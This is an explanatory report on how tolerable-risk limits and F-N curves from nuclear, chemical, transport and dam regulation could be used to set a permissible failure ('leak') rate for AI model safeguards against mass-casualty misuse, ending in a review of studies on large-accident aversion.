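# Societal risk limits from nuclear, chemical and dam safety applied to AI-enabled mass-casualty misuse

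## What do regulators mean by a tolerable risk?

A societal risk limit is a ceiling on how often an activity may kill many people in a single event. Regulators set such limits for nuclear plants, chemical works and dams because they permit these facilities to operate even though an accident could kill hundreds of people, and engineering cannot reduce the chance of one to zero. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar question about how often safeguards may fail on a model that could help someone start an epidemic.

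Much of the vocabulary regulators use to discuss tolerable risk comes from Britain. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, reporting on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the country's regulator of industrial safety, publish guidelines on the "tolerable" levels of risk from such stations. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992. This use of the word was new. Until then the size of industrial risks had been largely a matter for experts, some of whom thought the figures too uncertain and too difficult for the public, or thought that most people would rather believe there was no risk at all. HSE argued that experts should advise but that the people who bear a risk should have the final say on whether it is tolerable. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (HSE,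 2001) extended the approach from nuclear power to the other hazards of work and industry. HSE still relies on this framework and reports no change in its principles, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the British nuclear regulator, treats tolerability as central to its own decisions.

### Individual risk and societal risk

Risk here means the chance of a harm combined with its size. In everyday speech, people often use the word mainly for the size. As HSE points out, someone who watches a horse gallop at a high fence and calls it risky usually means that a fall would be nasty, whatever its probability. Engineers keep chance and size separate by writing risk as a list. In Kaplan and Garrick's *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), each row gives a scenario, its likelihood and its consequence. The likelihood is normally a yearly frequency, so "once in 1,000 years" means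 a chance of about one in 1,000 in every year, including this one.

A regulator can calculate two kinds of risk from such a list. Individual risk is the yearly chance that the activity kills one particular person, typically a hypothetical resident at a fixed distance from the plant. Societal risk is the yearly chance that the activity kills many people in one event. An activity can pass a test for one and fail a test for the other, as two invented sites show.

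The first site is a remote explosives store beside a farmhouse where one person lives. The chance that an explosion kills that person is one in 1,000 a year. HSE's ceiling for a member of the public is one in 10,000, so the store exceeds it tenfold, although it can never kill more than one neighbour. The second site is a gas terminal on the edge of a town of 100,000 people. Once in 1,000 years, on average, a release kills 100 of them, and which 100 depends on the wind. Each resident's yearly chance of dying this way is 1/1,000 × 100/100,000, or one in a million, which HSE regards as very low. The risk to the town as a whole is still too high, because HSE's limit for an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people is one in 5,000 a year, and the terminal exceeds it fivefold.

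Expected deaths, the average number of deaths a year, are also not enough to show whether a risk is tolerable. The Norwegian university NTNU calculates them by multiplying the individual risk by the number of people exposed, which gives 0.001 deaths a year for the store and 0.1 for the terminal. But a site that killed one person every ten years would also average 0.1, and people would react to it differently than to a hundred deaths in one accident. According to HSE, this is because a large accident causes other losses and raises questions of responsibility and public accountability that scattered single deaths do not. The public can therefore find the total risk unacceptable after a disaster even when the average risk to each person is low.

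### From a list of accidents to an F-N curve

An F-N curve is a graph of societal risk. Along the bottom runs N, a number of deaths. Up the side runs F, the yearly frequency of events that kill N or more people. Take an invented chemical works with five types of accident, sorted by death toll:

| Accident | Deaths (N) | Frequency a year | Frequency of N or more deaths (F) | Criterion line at N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
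| Fire in a storage shed | 1 | 0.005 | 0.00627 | 0.01 |
| Vessel explosion | 5 | 0.001 | 0.00127 | 0.002 |
| Toxic release inside the fence | 20 | 0.0002 | 0.00027 | 0.0005 |
| Toxic cloud over nearby houses | 100 | 0.00005 | 0.00007 | 0.0001 |
| Toxic cloud over the town at night | 1,000 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | 0.00001 |

Each entry in the fourth column, F, is the sum of the third-column frequencies from the bottom row up to that row. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) gives the formula for this sum. Only the town cloud kills 1,000 people, so F in that row is 0.00002, or once in 50,000 years. Two accident types kill 100 or more, and their frequencies add up to 0.00007. In the top row all five types count, and an accident at the works kills at least one person about once in 160 years.

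Analysts add up the rows because a single row means little on its own. Someone could split the cloud over the houses into a north-wind accident and a south-wind accident, each half as frequent. Each would look safer than the original, but the running total would be the same.

Plotted, the five values form a staircase that descends from left to right. Both axes are logarithmic, so each interval marks a tenfold increase; on ordinary axes the rare, deadly accidents would lie flat against the bottom edge. TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, a chapter of an online engineering textbook, explains that the area under the curve equals the expected deaths. This holds only on ordinary axes, so the area can't be judged by eye on a logarithmic plot. For the invented works, the expected deaths total 0.039 a year, just over half of which comes from the rarest accident. The textbook gives an example in which one accident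 kills 10 people with a yearly probability of one in 100, and another kills 100 with a probability of one in 1,000. Each contributes 0.1 expected deaths a year, but the curve shows the difference between them.

A regulator's limit appears on the same graph as a criterion line, above which the regulator calls the risk intolerable. Its height at one value of N and its slope define the line on logarithmic axes. The last column of the table assumes a line through HSE's point for industrial sites (50 deaths, one in 5,000 a year) with a slope of -1, meaning that the frequency limit falls tenfold for every tenfold increase in deaths. The line runs from one in 100 a year for a single death to one in 100,000 a year for a thousand.

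The works stays under the line at 1, 5, 20 and 100 deaths. Between 100 and 1,000 deaths, its stepped curve is flat while the line keeps falling, and the two cross at 500. At 1,000 deaths the works is above the line by a factor of two, so it fails. To pass, the operator could halve the frequency of the town cloud or reduce its death toll to 500. Making the storage shed safer would not help the works pass, even though the next death will most probably occur there.

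The slope of the limit line matters a great deal at high death tolls. With a slope of -2, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer. A line with that slope through the same HSE point would allow a thousand-death accident only once in two million years. The works would then be forty times over the limit at 1,000 deaths, and would also exceed it at 100.

Regulators need some basis outside the F-N graph for deciding how high to put the line. One old method is to look at the risks society already lives with. According to TU Delft, the best-known F-N graph came from a project for a petrochemical storage site on Tokyo Bay, where the tanks stood on soft ground in an earthquake zone. The engineers had to convince a regulator that the remaining risk was small enough, so they plotted their estimate beside estimates for other engineering works around the world. This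 argument assumes that society accepts the risk of whatever it has already built, which is a fair inference only where people knew about the risk and had some say in it.

HSE calls the technique helpful "in the absence of much else" and "if used sensibly". It also warns that its figures apply directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for a dam failure or a stadium crush. An F-N curve counts only deaths, so it omits other consequences of a large accident that HSE's nuclear document listed, including abandoned land, lost plant and the shock to political life.

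### Three bands, and why "tolerable" is not "acceptable"

HSE sorts risks into three bands, rather than the two that a line on the graph creates. It draws the bands as a triangle, with risk rising towards the top.

The top band is unacceptable. HSE rules out an activity in this band whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue it. The criterion line is the lower edge of this band. The bottom band is broadly acceptable. Risks in it are comparable to those that people treat as trivial in daily life. HSE will not usually press for further reductions, but the operator must still take any reasonably practicable precaution.

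The tolerable band lies between them, and most of the regulator's work concerns risks in this band. A risk there is tolerable only if it is also "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The operator has a legal duty to keep reducing the risk until the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The operator must also assess the risk on the best available evidence and review it periodically, since a precaution that was impractical ten years ago may be cheap now. If the invented chemical works halved the frequency of its worst accident, it would be allowed to operate, but it would have to keep reducing the risk rather than stop just below the limit.

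This is also where the choice of word matters. To accept a risk, in HSE's usage, is to be prepared to take it pretty much as it stands. To tolerate one is to live with it for the sake of some benefit, in the confidence that someone is controlling it properly, while keeping it under review and reducing it where possible. Tolerating a risk does not imply that everybody agrees to it. (HSE muddies this slightly by labelling the top band "unacceptable" when it sits above the limit of *tolerability*; "intolerable" means the same thing.)

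Tolerability therefore depends on a benefit, and HSE's examples are jobs, cheaper goods, electricity and water. The benefit need not go to the people who bear the risk. A dam endangers those who live just below it and supplies people much further away. HSE concluded that society can settle such trade-offs only as it settles other large redistributions of burdens and benefits, through public discussion and representative institutions. It described its numbers as guidelines to be used with common sense, not as fixed limits, and observed that what people tolerate changes over time, between societies, and between peace and war.

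### The same terms applied to an AI model

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk much as HSE does, as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. A risk threshold limits that combination, while a capability threshold limits what a model can do, such as giving competent help with a biological weapon. The paper recommends that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because developers can test capabilities far more easily than they can estimate risks. But a capability threshold does not by itself specify how much harm to expect, so only a risk threshold can be plotted on an F-N graph alongside the risk from a chemical works.

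Misuse here means that a person deliberately uses a model to cause mass deaths. Uplift is the extra ability to do this that the model gives a person, beyond what they could manage with textbooks, search engines and helpers. A model may provide a lot of uplift without adding risk if the people it helps have no wish to hurt anyone. A regulator would want to limit the AI-attributable risk, which is the risk with the model available minus the risk without it. The risk without the model is subtracted because some people would attempt such attacks even without AI, and a developer's safeguards cannot reduce that part of the risk.

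Two kinds of barrier can prevent deaths from an AI-enabled attack. Model-level barriers are in or around the model. They include training the model to refuse, removing hazardous material from its training data, screening its inputs and outputs with separate programs called classifiers, and banning accounts. Downstream controls are outside the model and mostly outside the developer's power. They include companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA, the police, and public health services that respond to an outbreak.

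The leak rate is the share of the AI-attributable risk that remains once the model-level barriers are in place. In symbols, let R₀ be the yearly frequency of attacks that kill N or more people in a world without the model, R₁ the frequency with the model available and unprotected, and R₂ the frequency with its barriers working. Downstream controls are the same in all three. Then

leak rate = (R₂ − R₀) / (R₁ − R₀).

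If a regulator sets a limit L on the AI-attributable frequency at that N, the highest permissible leak rate is L / (R₁ − R₀). In principle, this quotient answers the question about the epidemic. If it is above one, the model meets the limit without any barriers, though an ALARP duty could still require some.

An epidemic would resemble the gas terminal more than the farmhouse because it endangers an entire population. The chance of death for each person may look small even when the possible toll is enormous, so a test of individual risk alone could miss the danger. Regulators also drew their lines for accidents that kill up to about a thousand people, while an epidemic could kill millions. Using the same graph to set a limit for epidemics would mean extending the line far past the events it was meant for.

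Using a single leak rate also simplifies, because it assumes that the barriers reduce the frequency of small and large attacks by the same proportion, lowering the whole AI-attributable curve by an equal distance on the logarithmic graph. Barriers that stop novices but not trained biologists would lower only the part of the curve that novices account for. The leak rate also differs from the share of harmful requests that get past a filter. An attacker who is refused can reword the request and try again, so a filter that misses very few requests may still let a persistent attacker through. An attacker who gets an answer may still fail in the laboratory.

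## What limits do nuclear, chemical and dam safety set?

HSE's limit for industrial sites is one of about a dozen that regulators and professional bodies have published, and these limits vary widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 or more people, the boundary of intolerable risk ranges from one in 10,000 a year under the most lenient limit to one in a billion a year under the strictest. Part of the gap comes from disagreement about how bad large disasters are. The rest comes from what each limit covers, which may be a whole industrial site, a transport route or 100 metres of road tunnel.

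### Nuclear power

US nuclear regulation had no numerical limit on risk for its first twenty years. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of the public and left the Atomic Energy Commission to decide what that meant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), created in 1974, inherited this vague duty. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, the early regulators could not calculate the chance of a reactor accident. Instead, they made pessimistic assumptions about hypothetical accidents and never said how much risk remained.

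The idea of comparing accident frequency with consequence came from Britain, where F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed in 1967 judging a reactor by how often it might have accidents of each size. His graph had the form of an F-N curve, but he measured size by the amount of radioactive iodine released rather than the number of deaths. The Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC published in October 1975, gave regulators a method for calculating the risk from common water-cooled reactors.

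American officials had begun suggesting numerical limits before that study appeared. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission's staff proposed that a serious accident, meaning one that exposed people to more radiation than the reactor siting rules allowed, should happen less than once in a million years of operation at each reactor. In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that advises the NRC, also proposed one in a million, but for an accident with consequences like those of a mid-sized airliner crash. This limit was much looser, because an accident can exceed the radiation dose in the siting rules while doing far less harm than such a crash.

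The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 pushed the NRC towards a formal policy. The Advisory Committee's trial proposal of 1980 included a limit on total deaths per unit of electricity. For every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, slightly more than a large reactor generates in a year, the committee would have allowed at most ten expected deaths from delayed cancers, with a goal of fewer than two. It compared these figures with coal plants, whose pollution would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people for the same amount of electricity. For early deaths, the committee made the limits five times stricter and weighted large accidents slightly more than in proportion to their deaths.

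Two engineers at General Atomic, a reactor company, suggested two versions of a limit line for societal risk. At a frequency of one in 10,000 a year, one version allowed 100 eventual cancer deaths and the other allowed 0.1, a thousandfold difference. The choice between them depended on how much emphasis society wanted to put on nuclear risk.

The NRC adopted neither scheme. The safety goals that it issued for trial in 1983 and made final in 1986 limit the risk to people living near a plant, and they do so by comparison with the risks those people already face:

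- For an average person within a mile of the plant boundary, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- For the population near the plant, the risk of cancer death from its operation should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of cancer death from all other causes. "Near" meant 50 miles in the trial version and 10 miles in the final one.

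The NRC reasoned that living near a reactor should add no significant risk to a person's life and health. Industry commenters had argued that 1% would be more appropriate. When the NRC set the policy, an American's yearly chance of dying in an accident was about five in 10,000. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020) calculates that the first goal therefore comes to five in 10 million. Sandia National Laboratories prepared that survey, which compares risk limits from many countries and industries.

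A limit set as a percentage of one person's risk does not cap how many people a single accident may kill. Suppose 2,000 people live within a mile of a plant that just meets the first goal. The expected prompt deaths are 2,000 × 0.0000005, or 0.001 a year. The plant would meet the goal whether that figure came from an accident that killed all 2,000 people once in two million years or from one that killed two people once in 2,000 years.

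The NRC also wanted a measure that did not depend on counting deaths, because estimates become less certain at every step between damaged fuel and a fatal dose outside the plant. Its 1982 proposal therefore included a guideline that the chance of a large-scale core melt should be below one in 10,000 per year of reactor operation. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, gives the same figure for core damage and one in a million per reactor-year for a large release of radioactivity. At a reactor that just met both limits, one core melt in a hundred could lead to a large release. The limits apply to each reactor, so a fleet of 100 reactors at the core-damage limit would average one damaged core a century.

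Behrens and Özcan describe the core-damage figure as something operators must demonstrate. The Federal Railroad Administration calls it an objective and says it is not a requirement. It contrasts this with Finland and France, which impose a regulatory limit of one in 100,000 a year, ten times stricter than the American figure.

Britain's best-known nuclear figures also concern the risk to one person. ONR, as quoted by Koessler and colleagues, has the same ceiling as HSE for a member of the public, one in 10,000 a year, and treats anything below one in a million as broadly acceptable. The lower figure is the closer equivalent to the first American goal, and is only twice as high. The ceiling is 200 times as high as that goal, but a British plant at the ceiling would still have to reduce its risk under ALARP, whereas the American figure describes where a plant should end up.

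ONR's assessment principles add a societal target for accidents that kill 100 or more people, whether immediately or through later cancers. The total frequency of such accidents at a site should be below one in 100,000 a year, and the objective is one in 10 million.

### Chemical works and dangerous goods

HSE's industrial limit is a single point, 50 deaths at a frequency of one in 5,000 a year. HSE based it on the risk society had been prepared to tolerate around the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames estuary. HSE did not specify a slope for extending the limit to other death tolls, so any "HSE" value for 100 or 1,000 deaths is someone's extrapolation from that point. The line applied earlier to the invented chemical works is one such extrapolation.

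Another British body, the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Substances, did draw full lines for communities beside the roads, railways and ports that handle dangerous goods. It called a risk intolerable if the frequency of N or more deaths exceeded 0.1/N a year, and negligible if it was below 0.0001/N. For 100 or more deaths, the intolerable region begins at one in 1,000 a year. The line for intolerable risk is the most lenient in the Federal Railroad Administration's survey.

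The Dutch line for fixed sites is much stricter, at 0.001/N² a year, and counts only deaths among people outside the site. It starts at 10 deaths, where it allows one accident in 100,000 years. Because N is squared, the slope is -2, and at 100 deaths the limit is one accident in 10 million years. The steep slope reflects an aversion to large accidents, which may or may not be justified.

For transport, the Dutch allowed every 100 metres of route the same risk as a fixed site, then tested only the most dangerous kilometre. The Federal Railroad Administration objects to this because several dangerous stretches on one line would count as one. It also objects to dividing a route's total risk by its length, because a longer railway could then pass while a shorter one with the same expected deaths failed. The survey recommends adding up the risk along the whole route and comparing the total with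 the limit.

Belgium's regional authorities use 0.01/N², which has the same slope as the Dutch line but is ten times more lenient. Their line runs from 10 to 1,000 deaths, and they permit no accident that could kill more than 1,000 people outside the site's own workforce. Switzerland treats risks above 0.001/N², the same formula as the Dutch line, as intolerable and risks below 0.00001/N² as negligible. The upper Swiss line extends to 10,000 deaths and the lower to 1,000. Both apply to a fixed installation or to a 100-metre section of road tunnel.

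Hong Kong's upper line for hazardous installations is 0.001/N, with a slope of -1. It passes through one in 100,000 a year at 100 deaths and one in a million at 1,000. The line then drops vertically, meaning that the government treats any accident that would kill more than 1,000 people as unacceptable, however rare.

That cut-off sets a limit of zero, and an engineer can rarely prove that the frequency of an accident is exactly zero. According to the Federal Railroad Administration, many analysts therefore let the line keep sloping downwards, so that larger accidents must have ever lower frequencies. An operator can still meet a true cut-off by making the accident physically impossible, for example by storing too little of a toxic substance to kill 1,000 people, or by storing it far from a town.

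The survey's own recommendation shows how such limits spread. The Federal Railroad Administration needed criteria for moving natural gas by rail, a cargo with little accident history in the United States. Sandia proposed the two lines in NFPA 59A, the National Fire Protection Association's standard for liquefied natural gas plants. Risk is intolerable above 0.001/N and acceptable below 0.00001/N, and ALARP applies in between. Sandia chose these lines because a committee of experts had agreed on the values and because they fell in the middle of the range used elsewhere.

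### Dams

US federal dam safety guidelines followed a series of disasters. Congress passed the Reclamation Safety of Dams Act in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed in Idaho. The Bureau of Reclamation, which runs federal dams in the western states, and the Army Corps of Engineers now both use a guideline of 0.001 expected deaths a year for each dam. If a dam can fail in only one way and would kill N people, the guideline allows a failure frequency of 0.001/N, as Hong Kong's line does. Reclamation also has a guideline of one in 10,000 for the annual chance of failure, which applies even where few people live downstream.

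Most risk-based dam regulators use F-N charts, but Reclamation uses "f-N" charts, according to *Tolerability of societal risk criteria*, an article in *Hydropower & Dams*. An f-N chart plots the frequency of each particular failure against the deaths it would cause, without adding up the frequencies of different failures.

The difference can change the verdict on a dam. Imagine one whose F-N curve lies exactly along the line 0.001/N from one death to 1,000, so that it just passes an F-N test. Its expected deaths are the sum of F over every value of N:

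0.001 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.0075 a year.

The same dam exceeds Reclamation's guideline by a factor of 7.5. A line of 0.001/N and a limit of 0.001 expected deaths are equivalent only for a dam with a single type of failure and a fixed death toll.

The Australian National Committee on Large Dams (ANCOLD), a professional body, set limits with a different shape in its 2003 guidelines. For an existing dam, the limit falls from one in 1,000 a year at one death to one in 100,000 a year at 100 deaths, then stays constant for higher death tolls. The limit for new dams is ten times stricter and levels off at one in a million a year.

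ANCOLD flattened the line because it judged that, with present knowledge and technology, engineers could not realistically assure a lower chance of failure or estimate one reliably. This makes the limit more achievable, but the permitted number of expected deaths then grows with the size of the disaster. An existing dam that would kill 100 people if it failed may carry 0.001 expected deaths a year, while one that would kill 1,000 may carry 0.01. The Dutch line instead allows fewer expected deaths as the accident gets larger.

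### The limits side by side

The table shows the yearly frequency at which each body starts to call a risk intolerable, or the nearest equivalent where a body has only one limit. Each value is for accidents that kill at least the stated number of people.

| Limit | What it covers | 100 deaths | 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK dangerous goods, 0.1/N | Communities beside a route or port | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
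| HSE point, extended at slope -1 | An industrial site | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| ANCOLD (2003) | An existing dam | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| ONR | A nuclear site | 1 in 100,000 | No separate figure |
| Reclamation and Army Corps, 0.001 expected deaths | A dam with one type of failure | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Hong Kong, 0.001/N | A hazardous installation | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million, and none above |
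| NFPA 59A, 0.001/N | A liquefied gas plant | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Belgium, 0.01/N² | An industrial site | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million, and none above |
| Netherlands, 0.001/N² | An industrial site | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| Switzerland, 0.001/N² | An installation or 100 m of tunnel | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| NRC safety goals | People living near a reactor | No figure | No figure |

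Half of the organizations that give a limit for 100 deaths set it at one in 100,000. They agree less on the limit for 1,000 deaths, where the highest is 100,000 times the lowest.

Koessler and colleagues cite the same survey but give a different range for the acceptable frequency of 1,000 deaths, from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year. Their range describes the lower of a regulator's two lines, below which a risk needs little further attention. The strict end is Switzerland's negligible line. The lenient end is the British line for dangerous goods, but its formula, 0.0001/N, gives one in 10 million at 1,000 deaths, so the range should start there. The upper lines, which show the most risk a regulator would tolerate, run from one in 10,000 to one in a billion.

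Most of this spread is present at 10 deaths, where the lines start and the British limit for dangerous goods allows a frequency 1,000 times higher than the Swiss limit. Between 10 and 1,000 deaths, the British limit falls by a factor of 100 and the Swiss limit by a factor of 10,000, which widens the gap by another factor of 100, to 100,000.

The Swiss and British lines differ in height partly because they cover different amounts of activity. The Swiss limit applies to each 100 metres of road, so a 10-kilometre tunnel contains 100 sections. If each section were at its limit for 1,000 deaths, the risk for the whole tunnel would be one in 10 million a year. The British line covers all the dangerous goods that pass a community, which is a much bigger source of risk than one section of road.

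The remaining differences are choices that no calculation can settle. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's survey, no mathematical model can determine whether a given level of risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have reviewed and copied limits from other industries or countries, and that few did a systematic cost-benefit analysis. The agreement at one in 100,000 is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because the bodies involved may not have reached it independently.

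None of these lines was meant for events much larger than the ones in the table. Hong Kong's and Belgium's lines stop at 1,000 deaths, and Switzerland's upper line stops at 10,000. HSE set only a single point, at 50 deaths. If extended to a million deaths, ANCOLD's flat line for existing dams would still allow one event in 100,000 years, while the Dutch formula would allow one in a million billion years. These two limits differ by a factor of 10,000 at 1,000 deaths and by a factor of ten billion at a million.

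### Which limits bind in law

Few of the societal limits are legally binding in themselves. The American safety goals are typical. An NRC staff paper notes that the policy statement containing them was not a regulation, although it influenced many regulatory decisions. The NRC has mainly used the goals to decide whether to order "backfits", which are safety improvements to already licensed plants. It said in 1982 that its numbers should aid professional judgement and not replace it with formulas. The goals also leave out sabotage, which the NRC believed it had no basis for measuring.

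In Britain, operators have a binding duty to keep risks ALARP. Inspectors use HSE's numbers and ONR's targets as guides when judging whether an operator has met that duty. Behrens and Özcan note that numerical thresholds play a fairly small part in British nuclear regulation. An operator submits a safety case, in which it sets out a plant's hazards and argues that the risks are ALARP. ONR judges each plant individually.

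In the Netherlands, a government decree set a legally binding environmental quality requirement that limited an individual's yearly chance of death around hazardous sites to one in a million. The line for societal risk was an orientation value, which local authorities had to consider but could exceed if they gave reasons. In Switzerland, an ordinance on major accidents requires operators to assess the risk to the public, and the Federal Office for the Environment publishes the lines for judging the result. Hong Kong puts its criteria in its planning guidelines and in a technical memorandum under its environmental impact assessment law.

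The American dam guidelines direct agencies that own the dams they assess. Reclamation and the Army Corps use them mainly to decide which dams to repair first and how urgently. Reclamation now considers ALARP everywhere on its chart, including below the line. ANCOLD and the National Fire Protection Association are not government bodies, so their limits are binding only where a regulator adopts them or a contract requires them.

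The consultancy DNV GL studied whether European countries should harmonise their risk limits for transporting dangerous goods, according to a summary by the Federal Railroad Administration. It contacted 232 experts and officials from the European Union, Norway and Switzerland, and found no consistent approach. It proposed common criteria for individual and societal risk, but recommended that governments treat them as guidelines because national regulatory systems differ so much.

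## Should one large disaster count for more than many small ones?

Between 10 deaths and 1,000, the Dutch limit becomes 10,000 times stricter, while Hong Kong's becomes only 100 times stricter. The slope of each line reflects a judgement about whether deaths matter more when they happen together. Large-event aversion is the view that one event that kills N people is worse than N separate deaths. There are reasonable arguments for this view, but most survey respondents do not seem to share it. The view also gives little support for extending a steep line to events that kill millions.

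### How the slope limits expected deaths

An activity's expected deaths are the sum of F(N) over every value of N, because an accident that kills five people counts five times in the sum, once in each of F(1) through F(5).

Suppose an activity's F-N curve lies exactly on the line 0.01/N, which passes through HSE's point for industrial sites. The frequency of accidents that kill exactly N people is the drop in the curve between N and N + 1:

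0.01/N − 0.01/(N + 1) = 0.01/(N(N + 1)).

Each of these accidents kills N people, so together they contribute 0.01/(N + 1) expected deaths a year. Adding up these contributions over a tenfold range of N gives about 0.01 × 2.3, where 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10. The answer is nearly the same wherever the range starts. On a line with a slope of -2, by contrast, each tenfold range contributes a tenth as much as the one before:

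| Deaths in the accident | Expected deaths a year on the line 0.01/N | Expected deaths a year on the line 0.01/N² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 99 | 0.023 | 0.0018 |
| 100 to 999 | 0.023 | 0.00018 |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | 0.023 | 0.000018 |

The calculation is simpler for a hazard that can cause accidents of only one size. Høj's *F-N Criterion lines* points out that frequency times deaths is the same everywhere on a line with a slope of -1. Such a line therefore allows a hazard that would kill 1,000 people to cause as many expected deaths as one that would kill a single person. A slope of -2 allows it to cause only a thousandth as many.

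Economists express the same choice as an exponent, α, by setting the social cost of an accident that kills N people at N to the power α. With α = 1, every death counts equally. With α = 2, an accident that kills 100 people is as bad as 10,000 accidents that each kill one. For a single hazard, capping the expected social cost produces a criterion line with a slope of -α, so *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016), a research review, treats a slope steeper than -1 as a sign of aversion to catastrophes. Someone with the opposite attitude, which the review calls catastrophe acceptance, would choose between two risks with the same expected deaths by taking the one where the deaths are more likely to come all at once.

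### Arguments for extra weight, and replies

The idea that society is averse to large accidents became popular among nuclear engineers in the 1970s. They noticed that people put up with everyday hazards, such as car crashes, that kill many in total but worry about rare disasters. The NRC wrote in 1975 that the public seemed to accept more harm from many small accidents than from a few severe ones. This pattern is weak evidence for aversion to large accidents, because nuclear accidents differ from car crashes in many ways besides size. For example, drivers have some control over their risk of a crash, but people who live near a reactor have almost none over the risk of a meltdown.

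A better argument for aversion is that a large disaster does harm beyond the deaths themselves. A town that loses a tenth of its people in one night may also lose its school and its main employer, while the same number of deaths spread over 30 years would leave both intact. A large accident can also overwhelm the emergency services, so that injured people die who would have survived on an ordinary day. However, a competent analyst already includes those extra deaths in N, so giving N more weight because hospitals would be full counts them twice.

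Large accidents can also destroy trust. Rheinberger and Treich cite a study of people who lived near a nuclear plant in China. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, these residents thought an accident at their own plant was much more likely than they had before, and they found the risk much less acceptable. Fukushima was a signal that reactors might be more dangerous than people had believed.

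Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, accept that accidents act as signals but argue that there is insufficient justification for modeling an accident's effect on society with any function of N, the number of deaths. One reason is that what an accident reveals about future trouble does not depend only on how many people it kills. Three Mile Island changed American nuclear regulation, yet it caused no immediate deaths, so a formula based on N would give it a weight of zero, whatever the exponent. The signal argument is therefore a reason to worry about surprising accidents in poorly understood technologies, including small ones.

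Two examples in Rheinberger and Treich's review show that whether it is worse for people to die together can depend on who they are. The US President and Vice President do not fly together, because losing both would leave the government without its two leaders. The economist Thomas Schelling considered a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective, though nobody knows which. He thought they should all take the same plane. Each person's chance of survival is the same either way, but if they travel together, it is very unlikely that anyone will be left to grieve. Separating the leaders reduces the chance that they die together, while the family's choice increases it, so a single exponent cannot justify both.

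Avoiding large accidents can also conflict with fairness. Suppose a coin toss decides the fate of two people. Under one policy, both live or both die. Under a second, exactly one dies, and the coin decides which. Under a third, the same person dies however the coin lands. All three have one expected death. A regulator averse to large accidents will reject the first policy, but has no reason to prefer the second to the third if only the total number of deaths matters. Many people would object strongly to the third because it condemns one person in advance. The decision theorist Ralph Keeney showed in 1980 that this conflict is general when individual risks are independent, so a planner who wants to spread risk evenly will sometimes have to accept a greater chance of many deaths.

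### What people prefer in surveys and experiments

In *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety* (1995), Jones-Lee and Loomes studied attitudes to accidents on the London Underground. According to Rheinberger and Treich, the study asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident would be worse than the same number in separate accidents. The single accident was worse according to 20% of them, and 67% said the separate accidents were worse. When asked how to spend a fixed safety budget, 23% chose to prevent large accidents.

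The respondents still wanted a higher value placed on safety on the Underground than on the roads. Jones-Lee and Loomes attribute this premium entirely to control, voluntariness and responsibility, not to the possibility of a large accident. Responsibility also mattered in two later surveys, one face to face and one online, reported in *Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety* (Covey, Robinson and colleagues, 2010). Respondents put a higher value on preventing deaths caused by a failure of the railway than on preventing those caused by an adult victim's own irresponsible behaviour. An official who sees public anger after a train crash could easily mistake this concern about responsibility for concern about the size of the accident.

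*Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion* (Rheinberger, 2010) tested lay people and hazard experts on two tasks involving between 1 and 100 possible deaths. Neither group showed aversion to large accidents. In one task, participants chose between gambles with different death tolls, and most of their answers implied an exponent below one. In the other, they compared road safety options that differed in how often accidents happened and how many people died. The best estimate of the exponent was 0.84, which makes an accident that kills six people about as bad as 4.5 single deaths.

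Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies of this kind, of which 13 show catastrophe acceptance, three show catastrophe aversion and three are mixed. In one of the largest studies, Slovic and his colleagues asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, even though reducing the large ones would have cut expected deaths by 10%. In Sweden, members of the public also prioritized preventing frequent accidents that killed one person, while about 40% of public administrators favored each option and 20% had no preference.

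The three results that show aversion come from very different settings:

- Twenty-two senior French officials gave the probabilities at which an accident with 100 or 1,000 deaths would be as bad as a one-in-ten chance of ten deaths. Someone who counted every death equally would answer one in 100 and one in 1,000. The officials' answers showed strong aversion, but they were responsible for local safety and may have been thinking about the constraints of their jobs.
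- People who were asked what they would pay to reduce the risks of generating electricity paid more attention to the death toll of a nuclear accident than to its probability. The tolls ranged from 4,000 to 20,000.
- In a British experiment, 100 of 118 people would sacrifice one person to save 99 others, rather than expose each of the 100 to a 1% chance of death. When other researchers repeated the experiment, 42 of 53 people preferred the gamble.

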